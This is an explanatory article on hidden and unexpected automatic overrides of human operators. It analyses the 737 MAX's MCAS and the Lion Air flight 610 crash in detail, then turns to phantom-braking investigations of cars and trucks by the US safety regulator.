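# Hidden and unexpected automatic overrides of human operators, from MCAS to phantom braking

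## What an automatic override is and how it becomes a hazard

An automatic override is an action by a machine that changes or opposes what its human operator is commanding. For example, a car may brake while its driver is holding a steady speed, or an aircraft may push its nose down while the pilot is pulling it up. Most overrides come from a machine backstop, an automatic function that leaves a human in control and intervenes only when it predicts that the human is about to fail. Most drivers have encountered automatic emergency braking, which brakes when it predicts a collision and the driver has not reacted enough. The best-known backstop is MCAS, the function on the Boeing 737 MAX airliner that pushed the nose down when the wing met the oncoming air at too steep an angle.

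With a backstop, a human does the work and a machine can step in. Writing about automation usually describes the opposite arrangement, in which a human supervises a machine such as an autopilot and is ready to take over.

Automatic backstops are useful because people make mistakes, including some that nobody foresaw. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a set of design principles written at NASA's Ames Research Center, held for this reason that automated systems must be able to monitor the pilot, just as the pilot monitors them. But Billings added that monitoring works only if the monitor understands what the other party is trying to do. This is difficult for a machine, which can measure a pedal's position but has to guess why the operator's foot is on it.

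### Wrong, unexpected and hidden

People complain that an automatic override was wrong, unexpected or hidden, and they often make all three complaints together. Each of these faults can occur without the others.

Suppose an electric stove has an automatic cut-off that turns a burner off when a pan gets dangerously hot, or when nobody has touched the knobs for two hours. A lamp lights when the cut-off acts, and a label beside the knobs explains how it works.

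On Sundays the owner leaves a stew on low all afternoon. After two hours the lamp lights and the burner turns off, as on the previous two Sundays. The shutoff is wrong, because the owner hadn't forgotten the stew. But the owner expected it and can see from the lamp that it has happened.

Now a guest borrows the kitchen and lets a pan of rice boil dry. The lamp lights and the burner shuts off. This startles the guest, who read the part of the label about two hours but skipped the part about hot pans. The stove acted correctly and visibly, and the only problem is that the guest did not expect it.

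In the final case, the stove has no lamp or label, and the cut-off only lowers the heat under a pan that is about to burn. The rice is saved, and the cook never learns that anything intervened. The intervention is correct and surprises nobody, but it is still a hidden override, meaning one that nobody has told the operator about or that the operator cannot perceive.

The hidden case is the mildest of these on most days. It becomes a problem when the heat sensor breaks and the burner will no longer get hot. The cook will suspect the fuse, then the burner, then perhaps the pan, but not the cut-off, because the cook doesn't know it exists.

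Distinguishing the faults also matters because they need different repairs. A better rule for telling a forgotten pan from a slow stew would help the owner on Sundays, and a clearer label would have helped the guest, but neither would help a cook who does not know that the cut-off exists.

### Trigger, authority, override path, disclosure

A backstop can go wrong in any of four parts, and an old device from light aircraft shows most of them. Pilots of aircraft with retractable wheels occasionally forget to lower them before landing, so the Piper Aircraft Company fitted its Arrow series with a device that lowered the wheels automatically, as Billings recounts.

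The **trigger** determines whether the override acts, using sensor readings and sometimes the positions of the operator's controls. On the Arrow, the reading came from a small air-pressure tube in the airstream behind the propeller, which registered low power and low airspeed. A trigger can fail in two ways. A false activation occurs when the override intervenes although the danger it guards against is absent. One example is phantom braking, in which a vehicle brakes on its own with no obstacle ahead. A missed activation occurs when the danger is real and the override fails to intervene.

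Neither failure requires a broken part. A pilot may fly slowly at altitude on purpose, and the pressure in the tube is then much the same as when a pilot has forgotten to lower the wheels for landing. The Arrow's wheels would come down even if its sensor worked perfectly. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, a 2024 paper on misbehaving automation, calls a system literal-minded if it cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the real one, which means it can respond correctly to a situation that does not exist.

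**Authority** is how far, how hard and for how long the function may move a control once triggered. The function needs enough authority to prevent the harm it guards against, but if it has too much, a false activation does serious harm.

Another of Billings's examples shows how hard it can be to find a middle setting. If an engine fails just after takeoff, its propeller keeps turning in the wind and drags the aircraft to one side. Some propeller aircraft therefore carried a system that detected the loss of thrust and rapidly turned the blades edge-on to the air, which pilots call feathering. These systems gave critical help when they worked properly, but they also shut down engines that were running well. A feathered propeller produces no thrust, so a false activation removed all of that engine's thrust when the aircraft had little height to spare.

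The **override path** is any means by which the operator can stop, oppose or reverse the machine's action, such as pushing a control, pressing a button or flipping a switch. In the Arrow, a pilot who wanted to fly slowly with the wheels up could use a bypass switch, but had to hold it down the whole time. This was difficult because slow flight tends to require both hands for the controls and the power, leaving none free for the switch.

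Stopping a machine also does not undo what it has already done. If the cut-off has turned off the stove and the stew has gone cold, the stew will still be cold after the owner disables the cut-off.

Some designs deliberately restrict operators' ability to override the automation. Billings compared two airliners of the time, the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 and the Airbus A320. MD-11 pilots could exceed the automatic limits by applying extra force to the controls. The A320 had bank and pitch limits that no amount of force could overcome, and pilots generally had to turn off parts of the flight control computers to exceed them. Billings worried that firm limits put the designer in ultimate command while the pilot keeps the responsibility. But emergencies in which a pilot needs to exceed such limits are extremely rare, and Billings conceded that evidence for either philosophy would be hard to get.

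That leaves **disclosure**, which means informing the operator that the function exists, what triggers it, and whether it is acting now. Operators learn this partly from training and partly from displays and sounds during operation. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) offers a reasonable standard. An automated system should give clear notice when it changes modes, and it should always show its current state and the conditions under which it will change again.

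The feathering systems fell well short of this. Once a pilot had armed one, it acted without notice, which Billings counted as a loss of part of the pilot's authority. Disclosing too much can also fail, because a warning lamp does little good among forty other lit lamps. Billings thought too much information might be as bad as too little.

The danger of a fault in one part depends on the other parts. A false activation is a nuisance when the automation has little authority, but an emergency when it has a lot and the operator can't override it. Operators can only override something they know is there. Pilots and their instructors noticed this combination long ago. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, collected their views through conversations, surveys, incident reports and simulator studies. The cockpit automation they described was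 "strong but sometimes silent and difficult to direct when time is short," which means it had plenty of authority, poor disclosure and a poor override path.

### Automation surprise

An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. The term goes back to work such as *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997).

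Woods and Sarter explain that the hazard develops from a mismatch between what the crew believes the system is set to do and what it is actually set to do. The pilot may select the wrong mode, or the system may change modes by itself based on its sensors and internal logic. At first nothing looks wrong, because both settings happen to produce the same behavior. The crew discovers the mismatch only when the aircraft flies through the altitude at which it should have leveled off.

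Woods and Sarter report that crews generally notice the mismatch from the behavior of the aircraft rather than from their displays. They therefore notice it late and may not have enough time left to recover.

Operators surprised by automation often ask similar questions. Woods and Sarter list several, extending a list from Wiener (1989), *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines. Three of the questions recur in this literature: what is it doing now, why did it do that, and what will it do next? All three are requests for disclosure. A later question on the list, "How do I stop this machine from doing this?", is about the override path.

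In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues find that pilots in modern cockpits still ask the same sorts of question, and they add a reason why the answers can be hard to find. Two automatic functions may move the same control but respond differently when the pilot resists. The designer knows which function is active and can fully predict the result, but a pilot who cannot tell them apart finds that the same pull on the control sometimes works and sometimes doesn't.

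According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when three conditions meet:

- The system acts without an immediately preceding instruction from the human.
- The human has gaps in their understanding of how the system works.
- The system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and is about to do.

Much of this research concerns autopilots and flight computers, which pilots switch on and supervise, but it applies more strongly to backstops. A backstop always meets the first condition, because it is designed to act without instruction. It also meets the other two if nobody has told the operator that it exists and no display shows when it is acting.

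The second and third conditions also call for different treatment. Mauro, in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, names inadequate mental models and inadequate information about the automation's state as the two main causes of surprise, and argues that no single remedy can deal with both. The guest at the stove had an inadequate mental model, and a cook with no lamp and no label also lacks information about what the automation is doing.

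In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each pilot experiences about three automation surprises per year, rarely with serious consequences. A second analysis of the same survey, *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), reports that the aircraft never entered an undesired state in 90% of cases, and that one case involved damage. Of the pilots who said how the surprise came to light, 89% had noticed it themselves, while an alerting system had warned 7%.

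These figures are reassuring about ordinary cockpit automation but less so about hidden overrides, because a survey of remembered surprises leaves out interventions that nobody noticed.

Pilots who were asked what had caused their latest surprise blamed a system malfunction in 63% of cases. *Models of Automation Surprise* attributes most of these reports to pilots misunderstanding systems that were working, partly because aviation systems are highly reliable. That may well be right, but an anonymous questionnaire cannot confirm it. The answers do suggest that operators have difficulty telling a malfunction from a misunderstanding during a surprise.

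### Taking over at a bad moment

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic objection to the view that these hazards matter little as long as a competent human can take over when the machine gets it wrong. The short paper is mainly about industrial plants whose operators watch automatic controls and step in when something fails.

Bainbridge argues that if a human has to take over, something has probably gone wrong already, so the situation calls for unusual actions. The operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but is likely to have neither. Manual skills fade without use, and someone who has not been controlling the process has no detailed picture of its current state. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator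 who has to act at once does not have that time.

Not all of this applies to backstops. A driver whose car has emergency braking is already driving, so their skills are in use and they know what is happening on the road. But they have not practiced opposing the car. A good backstop seldom acts, so an operator's first encounter with it may well be a false activation. The operator must then keep doing the original task, work out that a machine is interfering, and find out how to stop it. A driver whose car brakes by itself on a highway has a few seconds to do this, with traffic behind, while Bainbridge's plant operators gave themselves at least fifteen minutes to understand a process that was running normally.

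## How MCAS worked and what it did on Lion Air flight 610

MCAS acted on the aircraft's horizontal tail, which has two moving parts that can each raise or lower the nose. The elevator is a hinged flap along the rear edge, which the pilot moves by pulling or pushing the control column. The stabilizer is the large surface in front of it. On the 737, an electric motor slowly tilts the whole stabilizer to set the aircraft's balance in pitch.

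Pilots use the elevator for quick pitch changes and the stabilizer to relieve steady force on the control column. A pilot who has to keep pulling to hold the nose level can press a thumb switch on the control wheel, which tilts the stabilizer until the column stays in place without being held. The aircraft is then in trim. If the stabilizer later moves nose-down, the pilot has to pull again to compensate. If it moves far enough, pulling can't keep the nose level, because the stabilizer is much larger than the elevator.

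The cockpit scale for stabilizer trim runs from 0 units, at the nose-down stop, to about 17, and each unit is one degree. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, uses these units throughout. Flight 610 taxied out with the trim at 6.6 units.

### A column that grew too light

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward. At a high angle of attack, the engine housings, called nacelles, produce some lift. Because they sit ahead of the aircraft's center of gravity, that lift pushes the nose up further. Sumwalt (2019), chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, told the US Senate in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* that this nose-up push occurred at high angles of attack and medium speeds.

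As an aircraft nears a stall, the pilot should have to pull the control column harder and harder to raise the nose further. On the MAX, the engines helped raise the nose, so the column became lighter instead. Section 25.143(g) of the US certification rules requires that the pull needed for a tighter maneuver not vary in a way that makes control unduly difficult, and that it never be so light that the pilot risks over-controlling.

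Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added MCAS. When the angle of attack rose too high, MCAS tilted the stabilizer nose-down, so the pilot had to pull harder to keep raising the nose. This was meant to restore the feel of the column. KNKT says the purpose of MCAS was to make column force increase more steeply and to reduce the tendency to pitch up, though people often call it an anti-stall system.

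MCAS was an unusual backstop because it detected an angle of attack that pilots would seldom reach except by mistake or in an emergency, rather than the mistake itself. Most crews would have flown the MAX for years without a genuine activation.

### The original control law

As Boeing first delivered it, MCAS worked in these steps:

1. It could act only in flight, with the autopilot off and the flaps fully up. (Flaps are the panels that extend from the wings for takeoff and landing.)
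2. One flight control computer compared one angle-of-attack reading with a threshold that varied with Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound.
3. If the reading exceeded the threshold, the stabilizer moved nose-down at about 0.27 degrees per second. The size of the movement depended on the angle of attack and the Mach number, up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, a limit that Boeing had raised from 0.6 during development.
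4. If the reading then fell back far enough, MCAS returned the stabilizer to its original position.
5. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the thumb switch. Releasing the switch reset MCAS, and if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS issued a new command.

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, and two flight control computers. Each computer used only the sensor on its own side, and only one computer ran MCAS on a given flight. The left computer ran it on the first flight after the aircraft powered up, and the two then alternated from flight to flight. A faulty left sensor could therefore trigger MCAS on one flight and not on the next.

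Boeing also had to disable an old protection while MCAS was active. On every 737, pulling the column back otherwise stops nose-down stabilizer movement. MCAS was designed to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so this cutoff would have blocked it. A pilot with years on older 737s could reasonably expect a hard pull to stop the trim, but it did not stop MCAS.

A full MCAS command took a little over nine seconds (2.5 / 0.27), and reversing it took longer. On flight 610, one six-second MCAS command moved the trim from 6.19 units to 4.67, about 0.25 units per second. The captain then held the thumb switch for eight seconds in all to bring the trim back to 6.27, about 0.2 units per second. At that rate, a full MCAS command takes more than twelve seconds to reverse.

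Now suppose that the sensor is stuck high, the trim starts at 5.5 units, and the pilot answers each command with two seconds on the switch:

- The first command takes the trim from 5.5 to 3.0. The pilot brings it back to 3.4.
- Five seconds later the second command takes it to 0.9, and the pilot brings it back to 1.3.
- The third command reaches the nose-down stop in about five seconds.

The whole sequence takes less than forty seconds. The US regulator's review of the aircraft (FAA, 2020) attributed it to two features. Any press of the switch, however short, led to another command, and each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount regardless of its current position. When investigators tried this in Boeing's simulator, one participant called the column "too heavy" after two full commands with no nose-up trim.

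Short presses of the trim switch were the worst possible response, worse even than never touching it. If the pilot had not reset MCAS by using the switch, it would have issued one command and stopped, even with the reading stuck high. Boeing's tests had found that a pilot could counter a single command with the column alone. KNKT traces the flaw to an assumption that a pilot who used the switch at all would keep using it until the aircraft was fully back in trim.

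### A sensor 21 degrees out

The aircraft, registered PK-LQP, was about two and a half months old. On 26 October 2018, on a flight from Tianjin to Manado, warning flags replaced the captain's airspeed and altitude readings. The fault came and went for two days. Investigators later found that a broken coil wire in the left angle-of-attack sensor lost contact in the cold. This failure was a nuisance but fairly safe, because the aircraft's computers detected that the data was invalid and stopped using it.

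On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the sensor with one taken from another airline's 737 in 2017 and overhauled by Xtra Aerospace, a repair firm in Florida. The replacement worked smoothly through its whole range but read about 21 degrees too high.

KNKT could not prove how the error arose, but it found a likely cause. Xtra calibrated sensors with an instrument that had a switch marked "relative" and "absolute". In the relative position, the instrument subtracts a fixed offset from every reading. Investigators set up a new sensor with the switch in that position and introduced an error of 25 degrees. The sensor still passed all the tests that the repair manual required.

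A mechanic who installs a sensor has to test it again. The engineer in Denpasar lacked the recommended test fixture and reported a satisfactory result from the approved alternative, which is to move the vane to its upper, middle and lower positions and read the angles. The engineer did not record the angles, and the photographs offered as evidence showed a different aircraft. Boeing and American investigators later ran the same test on a sensor with a deliberate error of about 33 degrees, and the error was obvious. Either the test in Denpasar did not happen as described or somebody misread the result.

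### The flight before

PK-LQP left Denpasar for Jakarta that evening as flight 043, with 182 passengers. The captain's stick shaker, a motor that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started at liftoff and ran for the whole flight, about 96 minutes. It took its angle-of-attack readings from the same faulty sensor.

Other alerts followed. The air data computers use the angle of attack to correct airspeed and altitude, so the captain's instruments now disagreed with the first officer's, and the messages IAS DISAGREE (for indicated airspeed) and ALT DISAGREE appeared. A light also warned of a fault in the system that gives the control column its artificial feel. All of these alerts came from one sensor's readings, but none of them identified the sensor.

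The captain had discussed the sensor replacement with the engineer before departure. He compared both pilots' displays with the standby instruments, decided that his own were wrong, and had the first officer fly. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to trim. An off-duty Lion Air pilot in the cockpit's spare seat noticed that the aircraft was diving. After three automatic nose-down movements, the first officer complained that the column was too heavy to hold.

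The captain concluded that this was a runaway stabilizer, a known emergency in which the trim motor runs without command. At 21:28 Jakarta time, roughly eight minutes after takeoff, he cut power to the motor with two switches on the center console. When he restored the power a few minutes later, the nose-down trimming returned almost immediately, so he cut it again. The crew trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight and landed at 22:56.

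They had countered MCAS without learning that it existed. In a report to the company, the captain wrote that the "STS" was running in the wrong direction. The STS, or Speed Trim System, also moves the stabilizer automatically, and 737 pilots knew about it. His guess was reasonable, because MCAS was part of that system and moved the trim at the same rate.

The captain recorded the two disagreement messages and the feel light in the maintenance log. He left out the runaway trim and the stick shaker, which he took for a side effect. An engineer in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure lines, cleaned an electrical connector, and released the aircraft at 02:30. The official troubleshooting steps for those messages would not have found the fault either, because they did not include measuring the sensor's angle. The airline's safety department acknowledged the captain's report at about 08:30 that morning,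 two hours after the aircraft had crashed.

### Flight 610

The next crew took off from Jakarta at 06:20 on 29 October with 189 people aboard. The captain, 31, had about 6,000 flying hours, and the first officer, 41, had about 5,200. The cockpit recording contains no discussion of the previous flight's problems.

The stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway, and within a minute the crew saw the same disagreement messages as the previous crew. The first officer asked the air traffic controller for the aircraft's altitude. The answer could not show which instrument was right, because the controller's screen displayed the altitude that the aircraft itself was transmitting.

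At 06:22:33 the flaps fully retracted, and the trim moved nose-down for about ten seconds, from 6.1 units to 3.8. The aircraft lost about 600 feet. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again and trimmed nose-up, about eleven seconds after the movement began. Boeing had followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds. According to a KNKT finding reproduced by the aviation news site AirInsight, the delay was understandable because the crew responded to the growing force on the column and not to MCAS itself.

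MCAS could not act with the flaps out, so the crew had found a remedy, though nothing in the recording suggests they knew it. About two minutes later the flaps began to retract again, without any recorded discussion. They were fully up at 06:25:27, and MCAS acted in the same second.

Over the next five minutes MCAS trimmed nose-down 21 times, about once every 15 seconds, and the captain trimmed back each time. KNKT's timings add up to about 95 seconds of trim by MCAS and about 120 by the captain. Because MCAS moved the stabilizer faster than the captain's switch did, the two almost completely cancelled out, and the aircraft stayed near 5,000 feet.

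This left the captain little attention for anything else. Meanwhile, the first officer was looking for the unreliable airspeed checklist. At 06:21:37, the captain had first asked for its opening steps, which pilots are supposed to know by heart. The first officer did not perform them, and found the page more than three and a half minutes after the request.

The checklist could not have helped much. One step required the crew to compare the airspeed indicators once the aircraft was "in trim and stabilized," which MCAS made impossible. Even if they had reached that step, an indicator was considered unreliable only if it was off by more than 20 knots, and the two sides differed by about 15. The controller also gave the flight eight heading changes after the crew reported a flight control problem. Declaring an emergency would have prevented most of these, but the crew never did.

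At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. He did not mention that the aircraft needed constant nose-up trim. The trim stood at 5.4 units, and KNKT's timings show what happened next:

| Time | Stabilizer input | Trim afterwards | Pull on column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | MCAS, 8 seconds | 3.4 units | |
| 06:31:08 | First officer, 1 second | 3.5 units | |
| 06:31:15 | MCAS, 3 seconds, then first officer, 1 second | 2.9 units | 65 lb |
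| 06:31:19 | First officer, 4 seconds | 3.4 units | |
| 06:31:27 | MCAS, 8 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 lb |
| 06:31:36 | First officer, 2 seconds | 1.3 units | |
| 06:31:43 | MCAS, 4 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 lb |
| 06:31:46 | First officer, 2 seconds | | |
| 06:31:53 | MCAS, until the recording ended | | |

The first officer trimmed for a total of ten seconds, while MCAS trimmed for about 24. He made up the difference by pulling on the column, with a force that peaked at 103 pounds. In testing, the certification rules allow at most 75 pounds for a brief two-handed pull and 10 pounds for a prolonged one.

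The captain was talking to the controller about altitude for much of this time. When the first officer said the aircraft was flying down, the captain answered that it was OK. By 06:31:46 the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. The recorders stopped eight seconds later, and everyone on board died. KNKT counted at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and 34 nose-up inputs by the pilots after the flaps came up for the last time.

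### Nine contributing factors

The first crew's survival is the best evidence that a crew could stop MCAS with the switches in front of them, but it does not show that the second crew simply failed to do so. The first crew had a third pilot watching the flight path, their captain knew about the new sensor, and they gave the controls to the pilot whose instruments worked. MCAS also did not look much like a textbook runaway, because it stopped whenever the captain pressed his switch and stayed still for five seconds after he released it.

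KNKT lists nine contributing factors, and five of them concern the design of the aircraft and what Boeing told pilots about it:

- Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond to a malfunction followed industry guidance but proved wrong.
- On the strength of those assumptions, and of an incomplete review of the accompanying alerts, Boeing judged it acceptable for MCAS to rely on a single sensor.
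- That reliance left MCAS vulnerable to one bad reading. (Boeing's later redesign compares both sensors.)
- The flight manuals and pilot training did not cover MCAS.
- A message reading AOA DISAGREE, which should have appeared when the two sensors differed by 10 degrees or more, did not work on Lion Air's aircraft.

The missing message hindered the mechanics at least as much as the pilots. If the message had appeared on flight 043, the captain would probably have logged it, and the troubleshooting steps for it lead to a check of the sensor's angle.

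The tests behind the first two factors were narrow. Boeing's pilots tested a faulty MCAS in a simulator, but the engineers produced the fault by moving the stabilizer directly. This didn't trigger the stick shaker or any messages, so the test pilots had one clear problem to handle instead of the half dozen that the Lion Air crews faced.

Three factors concern maintenance and record-keeping. Xtra missed the calibration error during the repair, nobody detected it at installation, and nobody logged the stick shaker or the runaway trim on flight 043. The ninth factor is how the accident crew handled the alerts, the repeated MCAS activations and the radio calls. KNKT attributes this partly to the difficulty of the situation and partly to weaknesses in manual flying, checklist use and communication that had already appeared in the pilots' training. The first officer's records mention trouble with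 manual control several times, and the airline had responded with extra briefings and practice.

Antara News' *Benang kusut penyebab jatuhnya Lion Air JT 610* reported that KNKT's chairman, Soerjanto Tjahjono, said the accident might not have happened if even one of the nine contributing factors had been avoided. This is clearly true of the sensor, since MCAS would not have activated with a correct reading. It is less certain that better information for pilots would have been enough. Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered a revised procedure for runaway trim on every 737 MAX, but Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed four months later.

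## Unprompted braking in cars and trucks

Automatic emergency braking relies on software to interpret camera images and radar echoes. If the software misinterprets them, a car can brake for no reason even when all its sensors are working. A bad sensor reading can also apply the brakes, much as a false reading from a badly calibrated sensor triggered MCAS.

### From detection to braking

An emergency braking system detects objects ahead with a camera, a radar or both. Mihalascu explains in *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?* that cameras help identify an object, while radar measures its distance and how quickly it is approaching. Either sensor can pick up something harmless. A sharp-edged shadow can look like an object in a camera image. Metal reflects radar strongly, even when it is a steel plate over a trench that the car could safely drive across.

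Next, the software classifies the object. A radar that measures height poorly can pick up similar echoes from a truck stopped in the lane and from a harmless bridge overhead.

The software also tracks the object to work out its position and speed. This only works if the sensor points in the direction the software is calibrated for. If a camera is off by one degree, an object 60 meters ahead appears about a meter to the side of its true position, which can be enough to make a parked car seem to be in the driver's lane.

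Then the software predicts where the car and the object are going. On a bend, the vehicle straight ahead may be in another lane. If the bend has a radius of 500 meters, the road curves away by about 3.6 meters, roughly the width of a lane, over the next 60 meters. A car in the next lane at that distance is straight ahead, and the system will treat it as an obstacle unless it has estimated the curve correctly.

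If the two paths meet, the system computes the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. Suppose a car is traveling at 30 meters per second (about 67 mph) and a truck 60 meters ahead is traveling at 20. The closing speed is 10 meters per second, so the time to collision is six seconds and the system doesn't need to brake yet. But if the software mistakes a bridge at the same distance for a stopped vehicle, the closing speed is 30 meters per second and the time to collision is only two seconds. Stopping from that speed takes about 56 meters even with hard braking, so the system can't wait for more sensor data before it brakes.

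The formula assumes that everyone keeps moving as they are. But a driver may deliberately close in on a slower car before overtaking it, and a car slowing to turn off will soon be out of the way. According to Mihalascu, real systems allow for changes of course and for the chance that the driver will still brake or steer.

Most systems then warn the driver with a light or a sound, sometimes prime the brakes, and brake if the driver does not react. The last source of error is the threshold for each of these stages. If it is set too cautiously, the car brakes for a real vehicle that the driver had already seen and was about to respond to.

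It is unclear how often each of these errors occurs. In a written question to the government in July 2025, the French member of parliament Romain Daubié named a shadow on the road, a disturbed radar and a misread sign as possible triggers, but gave no evidence for them (Daubié, *Rupture d'égalité relatif au mode de preuve des freinages fantômes*). France's environment ministry has asked drivers to report unprompted braking. Its questionnaire asks about shadows, low sun, bridges, tunnels, signs, roundabouts and overtaking, and whether the windshield, camera or radar has been replaced (Ministère de la Transition écologique, *Signalements freinages intempestifs*). This list is a fair guide to what investigators suspect, but it does not establish that any of these things causes braking.

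### Braking by cruise control

A car can also slow unexpectedly because its driver has switched on adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows for traffic ahead. The driver has asked cruise control to manage the speed, so it is not a machine backstop. Emergency braking normally stays on in the background whether or not the driver has thought about it. Drivers can find it hard to tell the two apart. Respondents to the French questionnaire can answer "I don't know" when asked which assistance systems were active at the time of the incident.

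The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), made the same distinction in its investigation of Tesla, which ran from February 2022 to June 2026 and covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. The investigation concerned only braking while the driver was using cruise control or one of Tesla's more advanced driving systems. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the closing document, calls this "separate and distinct" from emergency braking, which in these cars comes with audible and visual collision warnings.

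Drivers typically reported that the car slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. Many incidents happened in sunshine, with shadows on the road. Some of the data were also consistent with a link to Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to cancel the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

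NHTSA received 1,182 complaints and Tesla supplied 25,731 reports, or 25,900 in total without duplicates. None involved a crash or an injury. The agency closed the case without requiring Tesla to act, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but added that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists.

A brief false activation can be frightening and still leave enough room for the traffic behind, which makes the absence of crashes less surprising. Suppose one car is following another at a distance of 40 meters, both traveling at 30 meters per second. If the front car suddenly loses 20 mph and then holds its speed, the driver behind has more than four seconds to start braking. If the front car brakes hard to a stop, the driver behind has only about 1.3 seconds, even if both cars brake equally well.

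In February and March 2022, Tesla released software updates intended to reduce unexpected deceleration. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates may well have helped, but public attention also faded over those years, and the totals don't show how much each contributed to the decline.

### The American investigations of emergency braking

The other American cases concern emergency braking itself. NHTSA begins with a preliminary evaluation and upgrades it to an engineering analysis if the problem seems to need further investigation. The manufacturer may recall the vehicles at any point. The table includes Tesla for comparison. The table's report counts exclude duplicates where NHTSA removed them.

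| Vehicles | Number covered | Reports | Crashes | Injuries | Step taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue | over 550,000 | over 840 | 14 | 5 | Investigation opened, 2019 |
| General Motors midsize trucks | nearly 56,000 | 234 | 4 | 3 | Recall |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | 2 or 3 reports | Engineering analysis opened, January 2025 |
| Daimler heavy trucks | 250,000 | 347 | 24 | 13 reports, plus 1 of a death | Engineering analysis opened, October 2025 |
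| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz | 421,078 | 376 | 4 | 4 | Recall, May 2026 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y (cruise control) | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | 0 | Closed without action, June 2026 |

The Nissan Rogue was an early case. According to the insurance trade publication Claims Journal, NHTSA began looking at it after the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, formally asked for an investigation. Nissan had already told customers about a free software update, so NHTSA had to examine both what caused the braking and whether a voluntary update was a suitable response. Owners may not realize that a voluntary update fixes a safety problem, and some will never visit a dealer to get it.

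General Motors blamed its own case on badly calibrated software that made the trucks' front cameras trigger the brakes when there was no emergency, according to NTD's *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Cars in US Over Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). The same article mentions lawsuits against Nissan and Subaru over sudden braking. The plaintiffs in the Subaru case allege that the company's EyeSight system brakes for no reason and also fails to react in real emergencies. If both allegations are true, making the system less sensitive would reduce the first problem and probably worsen the second.

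Honda told NHTSA that some customers possibly did not adequately understand automatic emergency braking and its limits. But NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) reports that many customers said dealers could not reproduce the braking or had called it normal. Honda's explanation resembles the one researchers gave for airline pilots who blamed malfunctions when automation surprised them. It may be correct for some drivers, but even a driver who understands the system perfectly is at risk if the car brakes hard for no reason with another vehicle close behind.

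NHTSA's figures for Honda are also slightly inconsistent. The summary text lists two injury reports, while the table in the same document lists three, with eight people hurt.

The Daimler investigation covers Freightliner Cascadia and Western Star 5700 trucks from 2017 to 2022 and has by far the worst record of harm. About 7% of the reports involve a crash, compared with about 1% for Hyundai and less for Honda. Daimler maintained that the vast majority of false activations are very brief and slow the truck by only 5 mph. Even if that is true, a small minority of long or hard activations could account for all the reported crashes.

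NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), which announced the upgrade, also compares the braking systems that Daimler offered. Three versions of Detroit Assurance were failing at similar rates. A competing system, Wabco's OnGuard, had a significantly lower rate of claims on trucks of the same models and years. This comparison is some of the best evidence in any of these cases, since the two groups of trucks probably do similar work on similar roads. It suggests that heavy trucks can have emergency braking without frequent false activations. But the comparison does not include missed activations, so OnGuard might also have failed to brake more often when it should have.

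Hyundai's case is the best documented because it ended in a recall, which requires the manufacturer to file an explanation. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), Hyundai attributes the braking to camera software "conservatively tuned" to detect an impending frontal crash. The software could brake earlier than the driver expected. The new software adjusts the timing of the braking and how close the vehicle ahead must be before braking starts.

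The fault was also hard to reproduce. Hyundai started investigating in January 2025 after an owner complained, but did not reproduce the braking until 19 June, in a vehicle from its own fleet. It then collected driving data remotely from customers' cars and ran track tests in the United States and South Korea. A dealer is therefore unlikely to see the fault on a short test drive, and failing to reproduce it is weak evidence that the customer was mistaken.

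In March 2026 Hyundai proposed a service campaign to NHTSA. The agency gave feedback on 1 May, and ten days later the company decided on a formal recall. Hyundai estimated that 1% of the vehicles had the defect, though all are due to receive the new software.

### Reading the complaint counts

Most of the public evidence on phantom braking consists of complaints, which are useful for finding a problem and its likely causes but much less useful for estimating how often it happens. Hyundai reproduced a fault after an investigation that started with one complaint. The pattern of sunshine and shadows in the Tesla reports is also too specific to dismiss as general dissatisfaction.

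One reason is publicity. NHTSA had received 314 Tesla complaints when it opened the investigation, and nearly four times as many by the time the investigation closed. The agency noted that complaints came in around public events, including a Tesla recall, the opening of the investigation and several media reports. Drivers who hear about an investigation learn that the unprompted braking they experienced has a name and that they can report it.

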